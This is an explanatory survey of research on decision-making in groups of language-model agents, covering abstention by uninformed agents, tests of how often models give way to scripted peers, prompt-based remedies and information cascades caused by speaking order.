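In economics, the case for leaving D and E out of the vote goes back to *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996), which showed that an uninformed voter can do better by abstaining even when voting takes no effort or money.

In an example from Feddersen and Pesendorfer, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone wants the better option, and the status quo is better with probability 0.9. At least one voter knows for certain which is better, but nobody knows how many such voters there are. If the uninformed voters all choose the status quo, as seems sensible, one of their votes can change the result only when somebody has voted for the alternative. Informed voters do that only when the alternative is better, so each uninformed voter should switch to the alternative. But if they all switch, then by the same reasoning each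 should switch back to the status quo.

Abstaining avoids the problem. If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed vote matters only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only if it opposes that voter. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that, in elections that also include committed supporters of each side, an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for one option and voting for the other does strictly better by abstaining. Informed votes go to the right option, so the wrong option is more likely than the right one to be a single vote behind, and an extra vote is more likely to keep it from losing.

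The argument still holds in the contract group, even though A, B and C are not certain. Suppose E abstains and D votes at random. D can change the result only by turning a two-to-one majority among the informed agents into a tie. That majority is right 80% of the time ($0.384/0.480$), so D ties a right majority four times as often as a wrong one. If a coin-flip breaks ties, D's vote lowers the group's accuracy from 89.6% to 82.4%, the same drop as when D and E both vote by separate coin-flips.

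Having some evidence doesn't always justify voting. McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the model to voters whose expertise varies continuously. Every voter leans towards one option, but many with weak evidence abstain.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) tested the theory on people in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*. In sessions with groups of seven, students had to identify which of two jars the experimenter had chosen. Each student privately drew a ball that had a one-in-four chance of revealing the jar, then voted or abstained. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. When the jars were equally likely, students whose ball didn't reveal the jar abstained 91% of the time.

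Uninformed students abstained less often, 73% of the time, when one jar had a five in nine chance of being the right one, although the theory predicted that they would all still abstain. In other rounds, the jars were equally likely and a computer always cast four votes for the same jar. Uninformed students then voted for the other jar 77% of the time, close to the predicted 76%. Their votes helped cancel the computer's and leave the decision to the informed students.

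### Assumptions that fail for language models

The students knew whether their ball was informative, but D may not treat missing pages as a reason to abstain, since models often guess and the prompt may require an answer. D would also have to work out when its vote could change the result. A designer can't rely on D to do either, so the voting rule has to exclude D's guess without also excluding A's vote, which would do harm of its own.

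The jury theorem also treats accuracy as fixed, but A's 80% is an average over many questions. On an unusually worded clause, A, B and C might each be right only 30% of the time, and a majority of the three would be right 21.6% of the time. Adding more informed agents would make the group less accurate on that question, though it would help on most others.

Abstention can also introduce bias. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, point out that the theorem assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote is unrelated to the voter's preference. If agents who read the clause as a yes were more cautious than those who read it as a no, allowing abstention would tilt the vote towards no. Versions of the theorem in which only sufficiently confident agents vote need further assumptions about that confidence.

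With more than two options, independent guesses are less likely to coincide and so should do less harm, but this may not protect real groups, because models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

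## Testing whether informed agents give way to peers

D and E can still talk after they lose their votes. If A reads the termination clause correctly but changes its answer after seeing "no" from both of them, the group loses an informed vote. A designer can measure this risk before deployment by writing the peers' messages in advance and checking whether the informed agent changes its answer.

### A test with scripted peers

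The test needs questions with known answers and has three steps.

1. Ask the agent each question privately, and sort the questions by whether it is right.
2. Repeat the questions it got right, adding messages from several peers who all give the same wrong answer. The share it still gets right is its resistance.
3. Repeat the questions it got wrong, adding messages from peers who all give the right answer. The share it now gets right is its receptivity.

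Both scores matter because an agent that never changes its mind has perfect resistance but is useless in a discussion. Receptivity is harder to measure for an accurate agent. If A is right on 80 of 100 contract questions, only 20 are left for the third step, and the standard error of the receptivity score is about 11 percentage points.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran the largest version of this test in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Their prompt states that four other AI assistants answered the question, then lists lines such as "The answer is A." Such a line contains no evidence, and agent D could write it without having seen the contract, so the scripted peer is a fair stand-in for an uninformed agent. But the prompt doesn't indicate that the peers are uninformed, so the tested model can't rule out that each of them worked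 out the answer. Agent A is in much the same position when it reads a message from agent D.

The design goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a participant judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in roughly a third of trials. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) put the rate at 32% in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) puts it at 37%. A single ally who gave the right answer cut the rate to 5.5%.

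Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment for language models and kept only the factual questions that a model had first answered correctly. Llama-3-8B gave way more often as the number of unanimous peers grew. Adding peers made little difference when they gave randomly chosen wrong answers, so the extra dialogue alone did not cause the increase.

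*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) presents BenchForm, a test set that adds peers who are unanimously right and peers with a record from earlier rounds. Of the questions GPT-4o initially answered correctly, it got 24.4% wrong when six peers gave wrong answers, and 37.9% wrong when the same peers had been right in earlier rounds. The rate also rose for three of the other four large models. An uninformed agent with a good record on other questions may therefore be more persuasive than one with no record.

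### How often models give way

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice across 57 subjects), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science), and SimpleQA (short factual answers, with no options given). The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

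| Peer messages | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong peers, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers, bare answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers, claiming certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

A dissenter helped, apparently because it was right. When the fourth peer gave a different wrong answer from the others, average resistance on MMLU rose by only 1.5 points, within the margin of error, and fell for 14 of the 23 models. In the contract group, B would protect A by stating the correct reading, whereas an agent that disagrees for the sake of it might not. Even a correct ally doesn't always help. When Soffer and colleagues told 12 open-weight models that they and their peers belonged to the same group, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time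 when their peers were unanimous and 16.4% of the time when one peer from that group gave the correct answer.

Claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive in at least 21 of the 23 models on every question set. But Zhu and colleagues found that confident wording increased conformity in four smaller models, so the effect probably depends on the model or the phrasing.

The one-line reason ("It aligns with the standard interpretation") was nearly empty and added little, but real agents write more than that. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single peer's bare wrong answer with the same answer plus a plausible false explanation. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time without the explanation and 87% with it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 20% and 37% of the time. The study used questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates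 are too high for ordinary use, but the explanation also increased adoption in the third model tested. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that longer arguments and more capable peers did more damage, although those peers had been instructed to mislead. D runs on a capable model and can write a fluent argument about a contract it has never seen, so a test that uses a bare scripted assertion may well understate D's influence.

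Models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, four wrong peers reversed 1.8% of correct answers from Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and 83.7% from DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat. Model size didn't predict the rate, but more accurate models gave way less (a correlation of −0.64). Across the 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat still gave up 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, so a designer would need to test the specific model on the kind of question it will be used for.

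Current leading models also shift towards their peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on sentences with a missing word. It sampled each answer 100 times, then asked the model to choose between its favorite word and an alternative that all the other "participants" had supposedly chosen. If the alternative was a word the model sometimes produced by itself, its share rose by 22 points with one participant and 49 points with ten. If the alternative meant something very different from the favorite, its share didn't rise. With ten participants, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least towards the plausible alternatives, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted most, by 73. These shifts are not losses of accuracy, because several words can fit a blank.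 They suggest that D and E would have more influence over an ambiguous clause than over a plain one.

The MMLU averages give a rough estimate of how much D and E lower the contract group's accuracy. Suppose A, B and C each have 75% resistance and 60% receptivity, and D and E always share a guess that is right half the time. When the guess is wrong, each informed agent ends up right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and a majority of the three is right 64.8% of the time. When the guess is right, each is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, and the majority is right 98.2% of the time. The average is 81.5%, compared with 89.6% if D and E had said nothing, so they lower accuracy by about eight points without voting. If they also vote, accuracy falls to about 61%. Hussain and Nielbo measured these rates with four peers, and two would probably have less effect.

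### Misleading and correcting

A common worry is that peers mislead a model more easily than they correct it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested this on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with six scripted peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers were wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, up 47 points from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six were right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up 19 points from 32.7%.

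Part of this gap comes from the baseline. In the mixed group the right answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one, so the peers already favour the right answer. Harmful changes therefore start at a low rate and corrections at a high one, which leaves more room for harmful changes to increase. The difference between the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, is much smaller. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers offered no reasons that might have helped. Results also varied considerably between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time in both directions, whereas Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its correct answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

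Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were easier to correct than to mislead on all three question sets. On MMLU, they gave up 25% of their right answers when peers were wrong and corrected 60% of their wrong answers when peers were right. The figures were 59% and 70% on GPQA, and 82% and 94% on SimpleQA. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of five GPT-4o agents. After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, they found that agents corrected 33% of wrong answers when at least one peer was right and abandoned 24% of correct ones. Agents often failed to correct a mistake because no peer had the right answer, which was true for 49% of the wrong answers they kept.

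The asymmetry that Qu and colleagues report therefore does not hold for language models in general. But uninformed peers can do net harm even without this asymmetry. Out of 100 contract questions, A starts with 80 right and 20 wrong. Peers who guess will be wrong on about 40 of the 80 and right on about 10 of the 20. They have four times as many chances to mislead A as to correct it, so A's receptivity would have to be four times the rate at which it gives up correct answers for A to break even.

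### When following peers is reasonable

An agent that gives way may be reasoning well. As in the weighted vote, A's own reading multiplies the odds in favor of yes by four. Suppose the other four all say no, and A knows that two of them have the pages but not which two. If the two guessers choose independently, the four answers together multiply the odds in favor of no by 4 × 4 = 16. A should then switch, since no has an 80% chance of being right.

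Now suppose only D and E have spoken, and both said no. If A knows they have no pages, it should ignore them and stay 80% confident in yes. If A can't distinguish them from B and C, the probability of yes falls to about 53%. A would then have almost no reason to prefer its own correct reading, even if it reasoned perfectly. Telling A which agents hold the contract would remove the problem, if A used the information well.

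Hussain and Nielbo's results partly fit this picture. As the questions became harder for the models, resistance fell from 75% on MMLU to 41% on GPQA and 18% on SimpleQA, while receptivity rose from 60% to 70% and 94%. The models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly on their own. A model that is wrong so often has good reason to defer to four assistants who agree, but its deference counts as a failure on the few questions it had right.

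Other experiments found influence that is much harder to justify. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B six lines asserting the same wrong answer and described the lines as an unrelated random string. The models still abandoned 52% of their correct answers. They abandoned more after six copies of one unattributed line (75%) than after lines from six differently named speakers (63%), although repetition adds no evidence. Soffer and colleagues assigned their models to a "blue" group and told them that the peers were "green". The label carried no information about accuracy, but it cut conformity from 13.3% to 4.2%.

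In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the prompt said that the others would see their votes. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to that but conformed more when told that the vote would affect later evaluations. Five of the six also conformed more when told that the peers had seen the room, which is sensible. Models seem to respond both to signs that peers know something and to pressures unrelated to knowledge, and a resistance score combines the two. Keeping votes private would address only the pressures unrelated to knowledge.

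### Prompt sensitivity and lucky guesses

A model might also change its answer simply because it was asked twice. Hussain and Nielbo didn't include a control for this, but they did check how often changed answers matched the peers' answer. On MMLU, 84% did, compared with about a third expected if the changes were spread evenly over the wrong options. This check doesn't work for the contract question because the only possible answers are yes and no, so every change matches the opposing peers. An auditor has to repeat that question without any peers and compare the results.

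Hu and Qu ran such controls on six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how many correct answers the models abandoned:

| Text added before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
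| The same, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Asking again and adding extra text each explain only a small part of the effect. A wrong answer written into the context produced most of it without being attributed to a peer, and attributing the answer to a numbered person slightly weakened the effect. Removing D's name from its messages would therefore probably not reduce their influence, while presenting D as an expert might increase it.

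The control matters far more in some settings. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider without showing them any peer answers, and 37% of the answers changed. They had selected questions on which the agents disagreed, so the answers were unusually unstable. Of the answers that stayed the same after reconsideration, 29% switched to a peer's answer when the agents saw their peers' answers. On GPQA questions, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%, so the control should use the same instruction as the test with peers.

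Lucky first guesses are harder to remove. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. By this formula, a model that is right 37% of the time on GPQA knows about 16% of the answers, and 57% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. An agent that gives up a lucky guess when four peers disagree has hardly failed to resist pressure. On yes-or-no questions, an agent with 80% accuracy might know 60% of the answers and guess the rest, so a quarter of its correct answers would be lucky.

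Hussain and Nielbo tested informed agents by looking at correct answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers reversed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 22.8% and 54.8% of all correct answers. The method is somewhat circular because it selects answers that resisted a peer and then measures resistance to peers, so the lower figures may understate how often informed agents give way.

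Sampling the private answer many times avoids the circularity. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this for eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using short moral scenarios with pushback from a user instead of a group of peers. They drew 21 answers per scenario and subtracted the changes that occurred without the pushback. Across the ten models in their main analysis, a user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's answers were divided than when all 21 agreed. Unstable answers account for much of the effect but not all of it, since Claude Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points on the scenarios where all 21 of its answers had agreed.

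### Remedies in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell agents in the prompt to think for themselves. Hussain and Nielbo tested six changes to the prompt, four adapted from Zhu and colleagues and from Weng and colleagues, and scored each on both measures. The table shows how much each one changed the scores, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
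|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate: one peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation: ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered persona: you are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Anchored reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
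| Reasoning: work through the question step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity, the first five changes and the unmodified prompt fell close to a single downward-sloping line, which they call a frontier. The line explained 80% to 90% of the variation, depending on the question set. They had written anchored reconsideration to improve both scores, but it fell on the same line. Such instructions make a model give more weight to its own answer, but they give it no way to tell which peers are right.

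Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, gives a logical reason for this. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing which first answers were right. Hu measured how well signals such as stated confidence separated right first answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. A confidence-based filter that blocked about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

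Other experiments also found that reducing harmful changes reduced beneficial ones. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect and revise, harmful changes fell from 64% to 41% when all peers were wrong, and corrections fell from 53% to 33% when all peers were right. Hao and colleagues instructed the 20% of agents most likely to follow peers to be independent. Harmful and beneficial changes both fell, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

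Losing two points of receptivity for each point of resistance sounds like a bad bargain, but it depends on who the peers are. If an agent is right with probability $p$ alone, and its peers are unanimous and independently right with probability $q$, its accuracy after hearing them is

$$p\,[\,q + (1-q)\,r\,] + (1-p)\,q\,c$$

where $r$ is resistance and $c$ is receptivity, assuming that the agent keeps a right answer when the peers agree with it. For A, with $p = 0.8$, the MMLU figures for reflection raise accuracy by about 1.6 points when the peers are guessing and lower it by about 1.2 points when they are right 80% of the time. The two effects balance when the peers are right about 67% of the time. Reflection is therefore worth trying when an agent hears mostly from uninformed peers, and likely to backfire when it hears mostly from informed ones.

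Reasoning before answering was the only change that could improve both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into those where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and those that mostly require recall. Reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% on the first group, but changed neither by much on the second. On GPQA, where answers can often be derived but these models usually failed to derive them, reasoning raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, though an independent rater who knew only the criterion agreed on 56 of the 57. Qu and colleagues' smaller models also became less open to correction when they reasoned step by step, perhaps because they kept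 following their own earlier mistakes.

A successful derivation helps because it gives the agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers. The termination clause could also give A such evidence, and a designer could have A quote the clause and explain its reading before any message from D or E arrives. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that order for tasks with a derivable answer, although in their own test the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the model began to reason. They didn't test models that had documents to check. In Gong and colleagues' hand-off experiments, drafts sometimes overrode correct answers even though the second agent had its own evidence, so an agent probably has to go back to the pages for them to help.

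## Checking whether speaking order creates information cascades

The scripted tests fix the peers' answers in advance, but in a live group each answer may depend on earlier ones, so a single guess can spread. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) distinguishes synchronous rounds, in which all agents answer at the same time, from round-robins, in which they answer in turn and each reads the answers already given in that round. If D opens a round-robin with a guess of "no" and A defers to it, B sees two agents in agreement and has more reason to defer than A had.

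### When it is rational to ignore one's own evidence

An information cascade can form even among people who reason correctly. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) also showed, independently, that people who decide in turn will copy others instead of using their own information, and that the outcome is inefficient.

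In the model, agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability $p$. The signals are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Agents see all earlier answers but not the signals behind them. Each gives the answer more likely to be right, or tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

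Suppose the right answer is yes and $p = 0.7$. The first agent follows its signal, so the second can work out what that signal was. If its own signal agrees, the second agent repeats the answer. If not, the two signals cancel out and the second agent tosses a coin.

If the first two answers differ, they cancel out too, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. Suppose instead that both earlier agents said no and the third has a signal for yes. The first "no" multiplies the odds of no by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The second "no" is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. Its probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if no is right and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if yes is right, a ratio of 1.31. Together the two answers multiply the odds of no by 3.05, which outweighs the factor of 2.33 in favor of yes from the third agent's own signal. So the third agent should say no, although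 the probability that no is right is only 57%.

The third agent would have said no with either signal, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer. The fourth agent faces the same choice and also says no, as does every agent after it, so in this model a cascade never ends once it has started.

After two answers, there are three possibilities:

| Result after two answers | Formula | With $p = 0.7$ |
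|---|---|---|
| Correct cascade | $p(1+p)/2$ | 0.595 |
| Wrong cascade | $(1-p)(2-p)/2$ | 0.195 |
| No cascade yet | $p(1-p)$ | 0.210 |

If there is no cascade yet, the next two agents start again with the same probabilities. The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore

$$0.195\,(1 + 0.21 + 0.21^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.195}{1 - 0.21} \approx 24.7\%$$

A correct cascade forms the other 75.3% of the time. A hundred agents speaking in turn would therefore settle on the right answer less often than a majority of three agents voting privately, which would be right 78.4% of the time. Wrong cascades are less common with better evidence, but they still form 14.3% of the time if signals are right 80% of the time, and 6.0% of the time if signals are right 90% of the time.

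Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. If one agent openly showed its evidence for yes, the odds in favor of no would fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the next agent with a signal for yes would say yes.

### When the first speaker has no evidence

Now suppose that the first speaker is guessing, but the others take it to be informed. They are still right 70% of the time.

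1. Half the time, the guess is wrong. The second agent then also says no with probability 0.65, so a wrong cascade starts with probability 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325.
2. Half the time, the guess is right. The second agent then also says yes with probability 0.85, so a correct cascade starts with probability 0.425.
3. With the remaining probability of 0.25, the first two answers differ and the informed agents start afresh. A wrong cascade then forms 24.7% of the time.

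The total probability of a wrong cascade is 0.325 + 0.25 × 0.247 = 38.7%, 14 points higher than with an informed first speaker. If the guesser openly abstains, the second agent becomes the first speaker, and the probability stays at 24.7%.

The same reasoning gives the contract group's accuracy for different speaking orders. Suppose A, B and C are independent, are each right 80% of the time, and assume every answer is informed. D and E copy whichever answer is ahead, or toss a coin if the answers are tied. The majority answer wins after one round.

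| Procedure | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B and C vote privately; D and E abstain | 89.6% |
| A, B, C, D, E speak in turn | 84.8% |
| Random order | 72.7% |
| D, A, B, C, E speak in turn | 65.0% |
| D, E, A, B, C speak in turn | 50.0% |

In the last row, E copies D's guess, and two matching answers are enough to override the pages that A, B and C hold. When the order is random, D or E speaks first 40% of the time. When one of them does, the group is right 60.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% when an informed agent speaks first.

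### Whether language models follow the theory

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove that a sequence of language model agents will form a cascade in finite time with probability 1. Their proof applies to agents with two parts. A language model reads a text and reduces it to one of a small number of observations. A separate program then updates the probability of each answer by Bayes' theorem and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. Every later agent sees the answer but not the observation.

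The theorem also covers agents that pass their observations to a fixed number of successors, if the successors ignore the answers of the agents whose observations they receive. Sharing a limited amount of evidence therefore delays a cascade but does not prevent it. In one demonstration, agents using Mixtral-8x7B judged whether a user was spreading hate speech, based on observations that were right 80% of the time. Two runs with different starting beliefs both ended in cascades, and one of these settled on the wrong answer.

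Unlike these agents, ordinary deliberating agents usually give reasons, which can reveal their evidence, and they have no separate program to apply Bayes' theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a group of chat models will herd.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested how closely models' own judgments match the theory. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, along with the accuracy of each. When the evidence favored one option, the models chose it 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and the strength of the evidence.

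When the private clue and the advisers canceled out, the models followed the private clue 61% of the time in an investment task with 70% accurate information, 54% in a medical task with 67% accuracy, and 40% in a legal task with 55% accuracy. In the legal task, the models weighted the advisers about 1.55 times as much as Bayes' theorem implies, and their own clue only 0.81 times as much. Weak evidence may therefore make models rely too heavily on others, but the three tasks also differed in subject and wording.

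Other results suggest that models don't always learn from earlier choices as people do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated an experiment in which four buyers decide in turn whether to join a queue for a product, and uninformed buyers can learn from those ahead of them. No model reproduced all the human results. The uninformed agents may have misread the earlier choices, or those choices may have been misleading.

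In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu and Zhang (2026) analyze a simplified model in which agents attend to only part of what they see. If attention is narrow, the effective number of independent opinions stays bounded no matter how many agents join. Wide attention lets the group pool its information well only if every link carries influence both ways and every agent has the same number of links. A round-robin fails the first condition within a round because later speakers read earlier ones but not the reverse.

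### The Music Lab replication

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on cascades among language models, described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. All but one of the markets showed how many times each song had already been downloaded. Where people saw these counts, the songs' success was more unequal, and different songs became hits in different markets.

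Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Agents acted once, in sequence, and exchanged no messages. For each model, there were 17 separate "worlds":

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no information about earlier choices;
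- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw how many recommendations each song had, with the songs in random order;
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first.

There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all 13 models. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three sizes of Gemma 3.

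The main measure was how far recommendations in an influence world departed from those in the independent world. If $p_w(i)$ is song $i$'s share of all recommendations in world $w$ and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

$$D_w = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

after a small adjustment that avoids division by zero. It is 0 if the shares are identical. Every model diverged significantly under both kinds of influence. The average was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

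Influence also made the results less predictable. In the independent condition, two groups of agents running the same model produced almost the same shares. When agents could see the counts, identical groups favored different songs. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and three were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

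To see how much depended on early choices, Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' popularity with their appeal in the independent world and with the choices of the first 30 agents. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Independent appeal: weak | Independent appeal: strong | First 30 choosers: weak | First 30 choosers: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
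| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Early and late agents may like the same songs, so a high correlation with the first 30 doesn't prove a cascade. Shared preferences could explain much of GPT-5's result, but they can't explain Gemma 3 4B's, because its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly while largely departing from the model's independent preferences.

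Among people, the distortion shrank as the sequence went on. Between the first and second halves, the correlation between popularity and independent appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. It rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models' distortion might still have shrunk in longer sequences.

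More capable models were less susceptible. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. Under weak influence it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Today's leading models are more capable than any of the 13 tested, so they may herd less on this task. But lower susceptibility didn't guarantee self-correction, and with only 13 models that differ in many ways, the correlation doesn't establish that capability itself was the cause.

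The task has no correct answer, so divergence measures how far agents moved from what the same model would have recommended independently, not how wrong they were. The human comparison is also not matched, because people listened to real recordings, downloaded songs and chose how many to sample, whereas the agents read lyrics, made recommendations and had to sample four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents sample 12 songs instead, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained. The limit on sampling may also matter for the contract group if agents choose which pages to read after seeing which ones others found useful.

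### Speaking first and being read last

Questions with known answers can be used to test whether speaking order affects accuracy. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions and changed only whether the strong model spoke first or last.

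They measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the group settled on one of them. The strong agent's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Order had a much smaller effect on the group's accuracy, which was 68.8% with the strong agent first and 66.4% with it last. Both were higher than the 62.3% the strong model scored alone. These agents all saw the same question, so the weak ones were not uninformed in the sense used here.

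The AAAI conference paper *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It compared placing agents with correct answers first or last, and found that last worked better. With ten agents and one round of discussion, placing them last raised accuracy on logic problems from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini. It made no difference for qwen-plus, which was already at 94.0%.

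The two results are compatible because "last" means something different in each. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the agents answered simultaneously, so position meant where an answer appeared in the list each agent read before revising. Answers later in the list had more influence, whether right or wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the first speaker's answer shaped what the others wrote. A designer may therefore need to control both who speaks first and whose answer comes last in the prompt.

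Order effects may also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. The first speaker shifted attitudes in the opening rounds, but attitudes in the closing remarks tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started. These debates concerned opinions rather than factual questions, and a group that votes after one round does so before the effect can fade.

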